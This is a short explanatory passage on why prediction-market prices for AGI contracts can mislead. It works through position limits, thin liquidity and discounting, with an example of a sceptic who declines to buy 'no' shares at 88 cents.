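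An exchange may limit how much one trader can hold. A contract that settles years from now may also attract few sellers, so a large order pushes up the price. If a sceptic's buying moved the price of a "no" share from $0.88 to $0.92, the yearly return on the last shares bought would drop to about 2.1%.

Ana, who puts the chance of AGI at 2%, should pay no more than 0.98 ÷ 1.21, or about 81 cents, for a "no" share. At 88 cents she would not buy any, even though that price, taken at face value, implies a 12% chance of AGI, six times her estimate.
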